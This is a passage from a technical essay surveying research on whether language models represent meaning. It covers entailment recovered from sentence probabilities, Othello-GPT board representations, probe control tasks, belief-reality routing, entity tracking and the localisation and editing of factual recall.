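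Another difficulty is that the continuations are themselves strings of tokens. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) distinguishes strings from meanings. In its example, a model gives separate probabilities to "urgent review", "immediate escalation" and "routine follow-up", and a researcher has to specify which of these mean the same thing before using the probabilities to judge the situation the strings describe. Liu and colleagues could compare the continuations by what the model expects to follow them, but those further continuations are also strings, so the same problem would arise again.

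The definition also implies holism, since a model that learns of a new railway in Dallas will expect different continuations after many sentences about the city. The distance can at least measure how much the meanings of those sentences change, as holists who settle for similarity of meaning would want.

### Recovering entailment from sentence probabilities

In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) start from truth conditions rather than defining meaning by predictions. On this view, x entails y if y is true in every situation where x is true. They ask whether one could tell from a perfect model of people's text which sentences entail which.

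A simple example is a speaker who picks at random among true sentences and can stop at any point. After "I have two cats", "I have a cat" is always true, so the speaker is as likely to add it as to stop. "One is orange" is only sometimes true, so the speaker is less likely to add it than to stop. For such speakers, x entails y exactly when y is as likely to follow x as the end of the text is.

Real speakers avoid stating the obvious. The paper's main theorem therefore concerns "Gricean" speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who try to be informative without saying more than they need to. In a situation w, the probability that such a speaker adds y after x is proportional to

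exp(α · I(y | x, w) − c(y))

where I is the information a listener gains from y, c(y) is the cost of saying it, and α sets how much the speaker cares about being informative. According to the theorem, x entails y if and only if

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. If x entails y, then y adds no information after x. Stopping adds none either, so the ratio on the left depends only on the two costs. Saying y twice is just as redundant, so the ratio on the right is the same. Suppose a redundant "I have a cat" is a tenth as likely as stopping. Then both ratios are 0.1 when x is "I have two cats". If x is "It's raining", the sentence about the cat is news and the left-hand ratio might be 0.5.

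The theorem assumes that the model has the exact probabilities, that listeners take in everything they hear, and that the effort of producing a sentence doesn't depend on what came before. According to a later erratum, the equation can also hold for rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also prove, more generally, that some rule for recovering entailment exists for any kind of speaker, as long as differences in what entails what always affect the probability of some text, but their proof doesn't provide the rule.

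Estimating the probabilities by counting sentences would take too much data. The paper calculates that it would require about 10¹⁰ training sentences for sentences of length four, and about 10¹⁷ for length ten. A language model can generalize to sentences it hasn't seen, but it is unlikely to learn p(yy) accurately, since people seldom say the same thing twice in a row.

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the test to twelve models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The test distinguished entailments from other pairs better than chance, and it generally worked better with models that were better at predicting text. But on ordinary sentences the result was the opposite of what the theorem predicts, because entailed sentences were more probable than expected. Only a few constructions, such as sentences with "and" and "or", matched the prediction.

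The likely reason is that people are more redundant than Gricean speakers. In six collections of text, Merrill and colleagues found that between 0.2 and 1.9 per cent of sentences followed from the five before them, when they would have expected well under 0.01 per cent. One reviewer complained about a lemon in a beer, then added that it was not an orange. Other writers gave their reasons and then stated the conclusion. Merrill and colleagues suggest that an explanation makes its conclusion easier to take in, so stating it takes less effort. This could reverse the test, but their proposal doesn't yet predict which constructions will show the reversal.

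So the probabilities contain information about entailment, but learning how to read it required labelled examples. Someone with only the models and the theorem would have done worse than chance on ordinary sentences.

### Languages whose expressions have fixed meanings

Wu, Merrill and colleagues changed the language instead of the assumptions about speakers in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022). They call a language strongly transparent if each expression means the same thing wherever it occurs. One such language consists of formulas built from T (true), F (false), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ¬ (not). They trained small transformers only on equations between formulas with the same truth value, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F), and left out any equation between a formula and T or F alone.

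A probe then predicted from the vectors of two new formulas whether they had the same value. It was right 98.8 per cent of the time when the vectors came from a model that predicts the next token. Wu and colleagues then altered the language so that "not T" in one part of a formula made every T in the neighbouring part count as F, and the probe's accuracy fell to 79.9 per cent. The probe performed at chance when the model's training data lacked trivial equations like a = a.

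On a second model, trained to fill in blanks, the probe performed at chance even for the transparent language. Yet when a blank depended on a formula's value, the model filled it in correctly 95 per cent of the time. The probe may have missed the value, or the model may work it out only when there is a blank to fill, in which case there was no stored meaning for the probe to find.

English is not strongly transparent. Someone may want to meet Yuri Gagarin but not the first person in space, if they don't know that these are the same man. Wu and colleagues' probes failed to detect when replacing one expression with another for the same thing changes whether a sentence is true. But they tested only GPT-2 and BERT, and their experiment with blanks shows that a failed probe is weak evidence.

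### A limit on recovering what a speaker meant

Cheng and Cotterell (August 2026) stated the problem of context in a general form in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*. They use "meaning" for what a speaker intends on a particular occasion. Mandarin speakers, for example, often leave out pronouns, so a person may ask "have chewing gum?" after dinner and rely on the listener to understand "you".

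Let M be the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context, which includes any earlier conversation. The entropy H(M | U) measures in bits how uncertain the meaning remains once one knows the utterance. It has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first is the uncertainty that remains even for people who know the context, and the second is what the context resolves. The first theorem concerns a finite number K of possible meanings. If p is the probability of recovering the right one from any representation of the utterance, then

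p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(K − 1)

where H₂(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. If there are five possible meanings and the utterance leaves them all equally likely, H(M | U) is 2.32 bits, and the only value of p that satisfies the inequality is 0.2. No decoder can do better than guess.

A representation computed from an utterance can't contain more information about the speaker's intention than the utterance does, and more training doesn't change that. The limit also applies to Liu and colleagues' continuation scores, because the model computes them from the text. Even if a model assigned exactly the right probabilities to replies that suit "you" and replies that suit "they" after "have chewing gum?", the scores wouldn't reveal which one the speaker meant.

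The second theorem extends this to continuous meanings, such as colours, where a decoder succeeds if it comes within a distance ε of the right answer. Cheng and Cotterell choose as many reference points as will fit at least 2ε apart, replace each meaning with the nearest point, and apply the first theorem. Their proof assumes that an estimate within ε of the meaning always has the same nearest reference point. This fails for meanings near the boundary between two points. For example, on a scale from 0 to 2 with reference points at 0, 1 and 2 and ε = 0.5, a speaker might always mean 0.49 or 0.51, with equal probability. A decoder that always answers 0.5 is then always close enough, but the theorem limits its success rate to about 77 per cent. The first theorem doesn't have this problem.

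Cheng and Cotterell tested three language models and three vision-language models by training small decoders on their activations. In the first task, the decoders had to identify the pronoun in Mandarin television subtitles, about a fifth of which omit it. No model exceeded the calculated ceiling of about 0.93, and none did much better than reading the pronoun when it was present and otherwise guessing "I", which scored 0.85. The ceiling may be too low, since the calculation distinguishes only the twelve pronouns and their absence and leaves out clues in the rest of the sentence. In the second task, the decoders had to recover a colour from a description such as "Darkish red", which a speaker had chosen to pick out one of three colours. All six models stayed below the ceiling of 0.70, though that figure relies on the second theorem. Training on images didn't lift the vision-language models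 above either ceiling, which makes sense if the missing information was the context of the particular utterance.

A person who saw only the subtitles would face the same limit, so the theorems support a weaker claim than the title makes. A model could represent exactly what "you" means in Mandarin and still be unable to detect that a speaker had left it out. A model given the earlier conversation also has part of the context. Cheng and Cotterell point out that they consider only whether one can decode a meaning from a representation, and that whether a model uses the meaning is a separate, causal question.

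### Meaning that consists of predictions

If a text's meaning is the set of scores a model gives to its possible continuations, anyone who can run the model can measure as much of that meaning as they like. But they can't test whether the model uses it, because the scores are the model's outputs rather than an internal state that could be swapped or carried over into another task. Like Højer's behavioural test, this definition doesn't distinguish between a model that worked out its predictions and one that memorized them.

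On this definition, the meaning of a text changes exactly when the model's predictions change, so no experiment could separate the two. To test whether a model keeps meaning separate from the computation that produces its predictions, researchers need a kind of meaning they can specify without referring to those predictions, as Wu and colleagues could with the truth values of their formulas.

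## The state of a game or a program inside a model trained on text

Researchers can treat the position on a game board as the meaning of the moves that led to it. The moves determine the position, and anyone who knows the rules can work it out without consulting a model. The same goes for the commands in a program and the events in a simple story. If a model was trained only on the moves, commands or events, researchers can check whether it also tracks the resulting situation.

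### Beakers and board games

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether BART and T5 represent the situation a text describes. Both are transformers that encode a whole text before continuing it. Attention in the encoder also reaches later positions, so the vector at an early word can reflect later events. One set of texts listed the contents of several beakers and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict each beaker's final contents from the vectors at the words that first described it. With T5, the probe was right for 75.5 per cent of beakers, compared with 64.9 per cent for a network with random weights. It was right for all the beakers in only 14.3 per cent of texts.

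To find out whether the models used this information, the researchers wrote pairs of texts about the same beakers, one ending with beaker 1 being emptied and the other with beaker 2 being emptied. They then copied the vectors for the description of beaker 2 from the second text into the first, which should give a situation with two empty beakers. After the copy, 75.4 per cent of the instructions T5 wrote next were suitable for two empty beakers, up from 37.9 per cent. The copied vectors therefore affected what T5 wrote, and they may have represented beaker 2 as empty. But an instruction counted as suitable if it left the empty beakers alone, so vectors that only stopped T5 from mentioning beaker 2 again would have had much the same effect.

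Othello allows a more precise test. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc flips any line of opposing discs between it and another disc of its own colour, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs on the board, but a transcript of the game lists only the squares played, such as C4.

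In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million transcripts of random legal Othello games. Its most probable next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. They trained a second model without any of the games that open at C5, about a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still 0.02 per cent, so the model can't simply have memorized the transcripts.

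A linear probe for black, white and empty squares was wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares in every layer. A nonlinear probe, a small neural network, was wrong on only 1.7 per cent in the best layer. Li and colleagues then picked a square and adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe classified it as the other colour. They did this in several successive layers, because later layers otherwise partly undid the change. If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the model's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The model averaged 0.12 errors after the edits, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

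Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probe had failed because it was trained to detect a disc's colour, whereas Othello-GPT represents whether the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black exactly when m × t = 1, and no weighted sum of m and t equals their product. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right on 99.6 per cent of squares. Adding one of the probe's directions to the residual stream edited the model's representation of the board, leaving an average of 0.10 errors.

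The model therefore uses slightly different content from what the first probes looked for. A black disc that nobody flips is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next. The model also doesn't always depend on the whole board. From about the middle of the game, it often has the right legal moves before the layer where the probes can read the complete board. Editing the model's internal board still changes its predictions in these positions, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that several circuits contribute to them.

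Othello-GPT is a tiny, single-purpose model. But in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

### When the probe does the work

The main objection to these experiments is that a probe might compute the meaning itself instead of finding it in the activations. Suppose the activations contained only a list of the moves so far. Researchers train the probe on examples labelled with the correct board, so a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello and work out the board from the list. The probe would then be highly accurate even though the model represented no board. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to the nonlinear probes used on Othello-GPT.

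A decoder can work out the situation in a text itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026), a decoder recovered the situations in short artificial stories with 98.1 per cent accuracy from a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B. The decoder reached 98.5 per cent from the input embeddings alone. It had a built-in rule for updating the situation, so it could follow the story without relying on the model's layers.

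Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. If the real task is to read parts of speech, the researcher also gives every word a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. The researcher then trains a new probe of the same design to predict these tags from the same activations. The model can't have learned the random tags, so the probe has to memorize which tag goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang define the probe's selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random tags.

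On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the nonlinear one could have achieved this largely by memorizing words.

Control tasks only test whether a probe can memorize, though. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, because a word like "love" always has the same tag there, even though it can be a noun or a verb in English. A probe that computed an Othello board would have to learn rules. Random labels follow no rules, so a probe could fail to learn them and still be able to learn Othello.

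The objection is weaker against Othello-GPT. Flips depend on combinations of moves, so a linear probe couldn't work them out from a bare list. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how much of the board can be predicted without any flips and uses that score as a floor. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92 per cent of the gap between that floor and a perfect score. The edits to unreachable boards are also hard to explain if the activations contain only a list of moves, because no legal list leads to those boards.

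### Changing what the commands mean

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, designed a control for probes that might learn rules. They trained a transformer on 500,000 short programs for a robot on a grid. The robot has five commands: move, turnLeft, turnRight, pickMarker and putMarker. Before each program, the training text showed five pairs of grids. Each pair showed the robot's surroundings before and after the program ran, but the text never showed the grid between commands. After training, 92.4 per cent of the programs the model wrote for new pairs of grids were correct.

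While the model wrote a program, a probe tried to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each command. A nonlinear probe with one layer reached an average accuracy of 79.1 per cent. According to what Jin and Rinard call the syntactic record hypothesis, the activations might just list the commands, and the probe might have learned to execute them. They tested this as follows:

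1. They kept the trained model, the programs it had written and the activations from when it wrote them.
2. They gave the commands new meanings. In the "flip" version, turnLeft and turnRight trade places. In the "adversarial" version every command changes, so that turnRight moves the robot forward and move turns it left.
3. They ran the same programs with the new meanings, which gave a new position and direction after each command.
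4. They trained a new probe of the same design to read the new situations from the old activations.

Suppose the robot starts facing north and runs the program "turnRight, move". It normally ends up one square to the east, facing east. With the adversarial meanings, it ends up one square to the north, facing west. If the activations contain the list "turnRight, move", a probe can learn to execute it with either set of meanings, so a probe trained on the adversarial meanings should be about as accurate as one trained on the normal meanings.

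If the activations contain the robot's actual situation and no list, they would be the same for the programs "turnRight" and "turnLeft, turnLeft, turnLeft", because both leave the robot where it started, facing east. But with the adversarial meanings, where turnLeft turns the robot right, the first program moves it one square north and the second leaves it in place, facing west. No probe could determine which of these is correct from "at the start, facing east", so the new probe should do worse. The drop should be smaller with the flip meanings, because without obstacles they only mirror the robot's path.

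The accuracies for the robot's current situation were:

| Probe | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Nonlinear, one layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Nonlinear, two layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings, and the adversarial ones caused the larger drop. Part of that larger drop may have occurred because the adversarial meanings make the robot's path harder to compute from a list of commands. All five commands affect what the probe has to read in the adversarial version, but only three do in the original, where picking up and putting down markers has no effect on it. The flip version's paths are exactly as hard to compute as the originals, but the nonlinear probes lost only about two percentage points there. The gap between the original and flip meanings did grow as the model learned to write correct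 programs, which one wouldn't expect if the probe did all the computation.

Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations contain more than a list of commands. Their results support that, but the new probes were fairly accurate, which suggests that the activations also contain much of what a list would provide and that the nonlinear probes did some of the computing. Jin and Rinard didn't change any activations, so the experiment doesn't show that the model used the robot's situation to choose its next command.

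The result poses a difficulty for Bender and Koller, whose exception for code with tests requires developers to equip the model to interpret the tests, which nobody had done here. They could still reply that the robot's world also consists of tokens, so the model never connected its programs to anything outside text.

### What is stored and what selects it

Othello-GPT and the robot programmer each perform only one task, so studying them can't show whether other computations could use the same state. General language models answer many kinds of questions, and English texts often describe several situations at once. For example, after "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", a model has to give different answers about what color Anna believes the cup is and what color it is.

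In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (July 2026), Steele, Wen and Han studied how models with 7 to 14 billion parameters separate belief from reality. They looked for a small subspace (a few directions in activation space) where swapping only that part of the activation between two prompts would change the answer. A program found the directions by trial and error while the model's weights stayed fixed. Since a flexible enough search can find almost any structure in a network, they allowed only linear subspaces and compared the results with those from random subspaces.

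Researchers found a subspace at the colour word that controlled how the model completed "Anna thinks the cup is". When they replaced its contents with those from a prompt with another colour, the model gave that other colour. The same subspace was 87 to 95 per cent as effective on questions about reality, depending on the model. They call it a value slot. It stores a colour but doesn't determine whether that colour is what Anna believes or what is true.

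Steele and colleagues found what selects between the real colour and the believed one at the last word of the question, and call it a router. To check that the router doesn't carry a colour itself, they copied its contents from a prompt about a different object in a different colour. For example, they might take the contents from a prompt about someone who believes a bowl is green and put them into the prompt about Anna's cup, at the end of a question that the model would normally answer with "red". If the contents included a colour, the answer would become "green". If they only selected the belief, it would become "blue", the colour in Anna's belief. In every test, the answer switched to the believed colour in the prompt that received the contents. The same method worked in the other direction, from belief to reality, with a separate subspace.

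An exchange might succeed by pushing the model into a state it never enters by itself. The researchers therefore also removed the router from ordinary forward passes without replacing it. In OLMo-2, this reduced accuracy on questions about beliefs from 95.6 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made almost no difference.

A probe alone would have been misleading. In one of the models, a linear probe at the colour word classified with perfect accuracy whether the colour belonged to the belief or to reality, even though the slot that controlled the answers did not distinguish the two.

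In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested whether the router also works for paintings, dreams, the past and hypothetical situations. They trained a subspace on one kind of context, such as "If things were different, the cup would be green", and applied it unchanged to the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the trained subspace's effect on its own kind of context, the scores in the three models were 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71. Much the same directions work for beliefs, memories and hypotheticals, so context selection passes the third test fairly well.

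Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. Intervening on a subspace trained to change the reported colour changed it every time, but never changed who received the object. Intervening on another subspace changed the recipient every time, but the reported colour only 32 per cent of the time. They conclude that the value a model reports is separate from the value it reasons with. If so, no single state for "blue" serves both purposes.

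But they intervened at layer 34 of 36, by which point the model may already have applied the rule. If so, the subspace for the recipient would contain the conclusion rather than the colour. In another model, Falcon3-3B, they intervened at layer 13 of 22, and intervening on the subspace for the reported colour also changed the recipient 49 per cent of the time. Exchanging the colour at several depths would show whether the report and the rule both depend on the same earlier state.

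### Stories that models don't update as they read

A model that stores colours and selects among them may still not track a whole situation the way Othello-GPT tracks a board. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave language models stories about seven boxes. Each story listed the contents of every box, then gave changes such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ended with "Box 1 contains the". Linear probes on CodeLlama-13B at the last word were nearly 90 per cent accurate at detecting whether an object was in the box named in that final sentence, but less than 30 per cent accurate at identifying which box each mentioned object was in.

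Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant sentences once it reaches the question, rather than updating the boxes as the story goes on. They also found that it handles "remove" by suppressing the object's name in general, rather than taking the object out of one box. This predicted mistakes that they then found in the models' answers. Failed linear probes alone are weak evidence that the model keeps no proper record of the boxes, but these mistakes are independent evidence of it.

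Othello games and stories about boxes may make different demands on a model. Almost any disc on an Othello board can affect which moves are legal next, so it helps to have the whole board ready at every move. A story about boxes names its objects, and the model can look back at the relevant sentences when it has to answer a question. In that case, the model works out the contents of Box 1 in order to answer, and its activations contain no finished description of the scene that it could use for different questions.

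## Recalling a single fact

The stories about boxes contain everything a model needs to answer questions about them, but the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" doesn't contain its answer, so a model that continues it with "Paris" has to get the answer from its weights. Researchers usually write such a fact as a triple of subject (the Eiffel Tower), relation (is in the city of) and object (Paris). They have tried to find where in the network a model retrieves the object for a given subject, and whether it stores the fact there.

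### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place with a method they call causal tracing. It spoils the model's information about the subject and then checks which activation, once restored, brings the answer back. This takes three forward passes:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researchers save every activation and record the probability of "Paris".
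2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model loses much of its information about which subject the prompt concerns, and "Paris" becomes less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add noise again, but at one token position and one layer they put back the activation from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

The indirect effect of that activation is the probability it recovers:

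IE = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The total effect of the noise is P(clean) − P(corrupted). *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring an activation raised the probability to 0.6, the indirect effect would be 0.599, about 65 per cent of the total.

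Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Activations at the end of the prompt also had large effects in the last layers, as expected, since the model computes its prediction from them. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP layers' outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

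To test the role of the MLP layers, the researchers restored an activation at that token while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Activations from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers mostly kept it. This suggests that the low layers identify the subject and that the middle MLP layers must process this information before it helps with the answer. Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLP layers receive a vector identifying the subject and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

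Causal tracing can show that the model uses the activation at "Tower", but not what that activation contains. It might already contain "Paris", or only enough information about the tower for later layers to find "Paris".

### From the subject to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined what the subject's vector contains and how the models get from that vector to the answer. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on about 1,200 facts that each model completed correctly.

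Only attention moves information between positions, so they blocked it for a few layers at a time by setting chosen attention weights to zero. When the last position couldn't attend to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60 per cent. When it couldn't attend to the other words, the probability fell by 35 to 45 per cent, but the layers where this mattered came earlier. The last position therefore receives the relation before it receives the subject, and this held for different word orders. Geva and colleagues describe recall in three stages:

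1. **Subject enrichment:** in the early layers, mainly the MLP parts add information about the subject to the vector at its last token.
2. **Relation propagation:** attention brings information about the relation to the last position of the prompt.
3. **Attribute extraction:** in the upper layers, attention heads at the last position use the relation to get the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

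To see the enrichment, the researchers treated the vector at the subject's last token as if it were the model's final vector and converted it into scores for tokens. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words from the paragraphs. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J for the average of the subject's input embeddings.

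Some of the enrichment may be loose association rather than knowledge, however, because a word from a paragraph about the subject doesn't necessarily correspond to a fact about it. The list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, includes "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

Each position receives information only from earlier ones, so the vectors at "The Eiffel Tower" are identical whether the text continues with "is in the city of" or "was designed by". Whatever the model adds to those vectors must therefore serve any question that might follow. This settles only part of the question of reuse, because questions about the tower's city and its country could still use different parts of the vectors.

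Geva and colleagues found that attention heads extracted the attribute in about 70 per cent of predictions, and that these heads' own weights often contained mappings from subjects to attributes. This complicates the proposal that attention merely copies a finished answer, because a head may itself turn something about the tower into "Paris". According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLP layers play a key role in recalling facts in GPT-type models, while Qwen-type models rely more on attention.

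### Where tracing points and where editing works

Meng and colleagues also tested their proposal by changing a model's weights. They treat the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory that turns keys into values. A key k is the pattern of neuron activations that a subject produces, and the value Wk is what the layer adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they compute its key k*, search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", and replace W with

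W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

where C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. If (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk is zero for some other key k, its value doesn't change at all, and C makes the disturbance to common keys as small as possible. On a standard test, this method, called ROME, made GPT-2 XL give the desired answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

Tracing points to the middle MLP layers and editing one of them works, which suggests that they store the fact but doesn't prove it. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing effects and editing success are correlated for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each at several layers. For every fact and layer, they compared the share of the lost probability that tracing recovered with how much the edit raised the probability of a new, false answer. If tracing finds where a fact is stored,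 edits should succeed most where the tracing effect is largest.

At layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits to layers 4 to 9 could change them.

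The result calls for caution because the edits achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible improvement at every layer except the last. Tracing therefore had little variation to predict, and much of the 94.7 per cent may reflect only failures at the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues obtained the same general result with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. Also, if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

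Tracing results predicted editing success better when Hase and colleagues made the two tasks more alike. They added noise to the subject and edited the weights to bring back the true answer, which is close to what restoring an activation does. Even then, the choice of layer predicted editing success far better than tracing did.

An edit could work even at a layer that doesn't store the fact, because every layer adds to the same sum, the residual stream. An edit at layer 6 could add enough "Paris" to outweigh the "Seattle" that a later layer contributes. It would then override the old fact without changing the weights that produce "Seattle".

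This undermines the usual argument that a model stores a fact in a particular place. Tracing shows that information needed for the answer passes through an activation, and editing shows that changing certain weights changes the answer. Neither shows that the model normally gets the answer from those weights alone. The experiment with corrupted MLP outputs comes closer, because it tests whether the answer depends on what the MLP layers compute, but it identifies a range of layers rather than a specific location for each fact.

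### Describing neurons by what they add

A fact spread over many layers might still have recognizable parts. Researchers have usually described a neuron by the texts that activate it, which is why so many neurons look polysemantic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, instead describes a neuron by what it contributes to the output. The study interprets a neuron's output vector, w, using the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading out the concepts in a model's intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, *Circuits Updates*, 2026).

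One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 32 layers. The neuron is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. On both prompts it adds "John", which is part of the tool's name, John the Ripper, and the name of the Gospel's traditional author. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged only by these inputs, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention "John".

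The sign of the activation also matters. In Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, and the product can be negative. This neuron's gate is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron adds a multiple of −w. Someone who looked up the meaning of w would therefore miss "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that most neurons in a Qwen model have a single role or one that matters far more than the rest. The 1 per cent figure is a share of cases rather than neurons, so a neuron could still add one concept in some texts and a different one in others.

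The example of "John" also shows that a single readable output needn't correspond to a single meaning. The password cracker and the evangelist share only a name, so the neuron's contribution is closer to "say John" than to a concept of either, just as a state on the way to "Austin" might only make that word more likely. This is less surprising so near the end of the network, where the model has to produce a token.

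Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that a vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, though in principle one that stands for "John" in one layer could stand for something else twenty layers earlier. This is some evidence that content stays fixed while the operations on it vary. The architecture may partly explain the finding, though. What a layer adds remains in the residual stream unless later layers cancel it, so a vector that directly raises the score of "John" could do so from almost any layer.

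Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off to find out how a model recalls a fact. They usually had to switch off many neurons, generally ones that stood for concepts related to the fact, before the model gave a wrong answer. They conclude that models recall facts through several paths that researchers can interpret, so a fact can be distributed across many neurons and still be readable. If the fact were the Eiffel Tower's location, some neurons might add "Paris" and others "France" or "landmark", each making the correct answer a little more likely.

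Arora and colleagues, by contrast, found small sets of neurons that carry out a step such as mapping a city to its state, and steered these neurons to change the output. The results are compatible because strongly steering a few neurons can produce a new answer, while removing the same neurons may leave enough other paths to produce the old one.

The difference matters when developers try to make a model forget something. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had undergone "unlearning" of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

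### Whether recalling a fact is inference

A person who says that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris usually remembers this rather than working it out. As with Dallas and Texas, theories of meaning disagree about whether the location is part of what the name means or a separate fact the speaker knows.

The stages of recall don't clearly separate a word's meaning from other facts about the thing it names. The model enriches the subject before it reads the question, which resembles understanding a name, and later extracts one attribute, which resembles answering. But the enrichment includes facts that people don't need in order to understand the name. In GPT-J, the vector for "Chromecast", a gadget for playing video on a television, gives high scores to "device", "Google" and "2016". Someone who didn't know that a Chromecast was a device would hardly understand the word, but people can use it competently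 without knowing who makes it. The vector contains both kinds of information, with nothing to mark the difference.

If we instead put the border at the input embeddings, which Grindrod treats as standing meanings, too little counts as meaning. The name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea enters the model as "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", and none of these pieces has an embedding that stands for him. The model must combine them before it can have anything like a concept of Mennea. It combines them in the same vector where the early layers add what it has learned about him, so recognizing his name and recalling facts about him may be parts of one process.

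To edit facts, Meng and colleagues had to separate what a subject is from other facts about it, which is the analytic/synthetic problem again. When they search for v*, they penalize changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", to preserve what they call the subject's "essence". The edited Space Needle should move to Paris but still be a tower. This distinction is sensible, but it comes from the researchers' objective and not from a division they found in the model.

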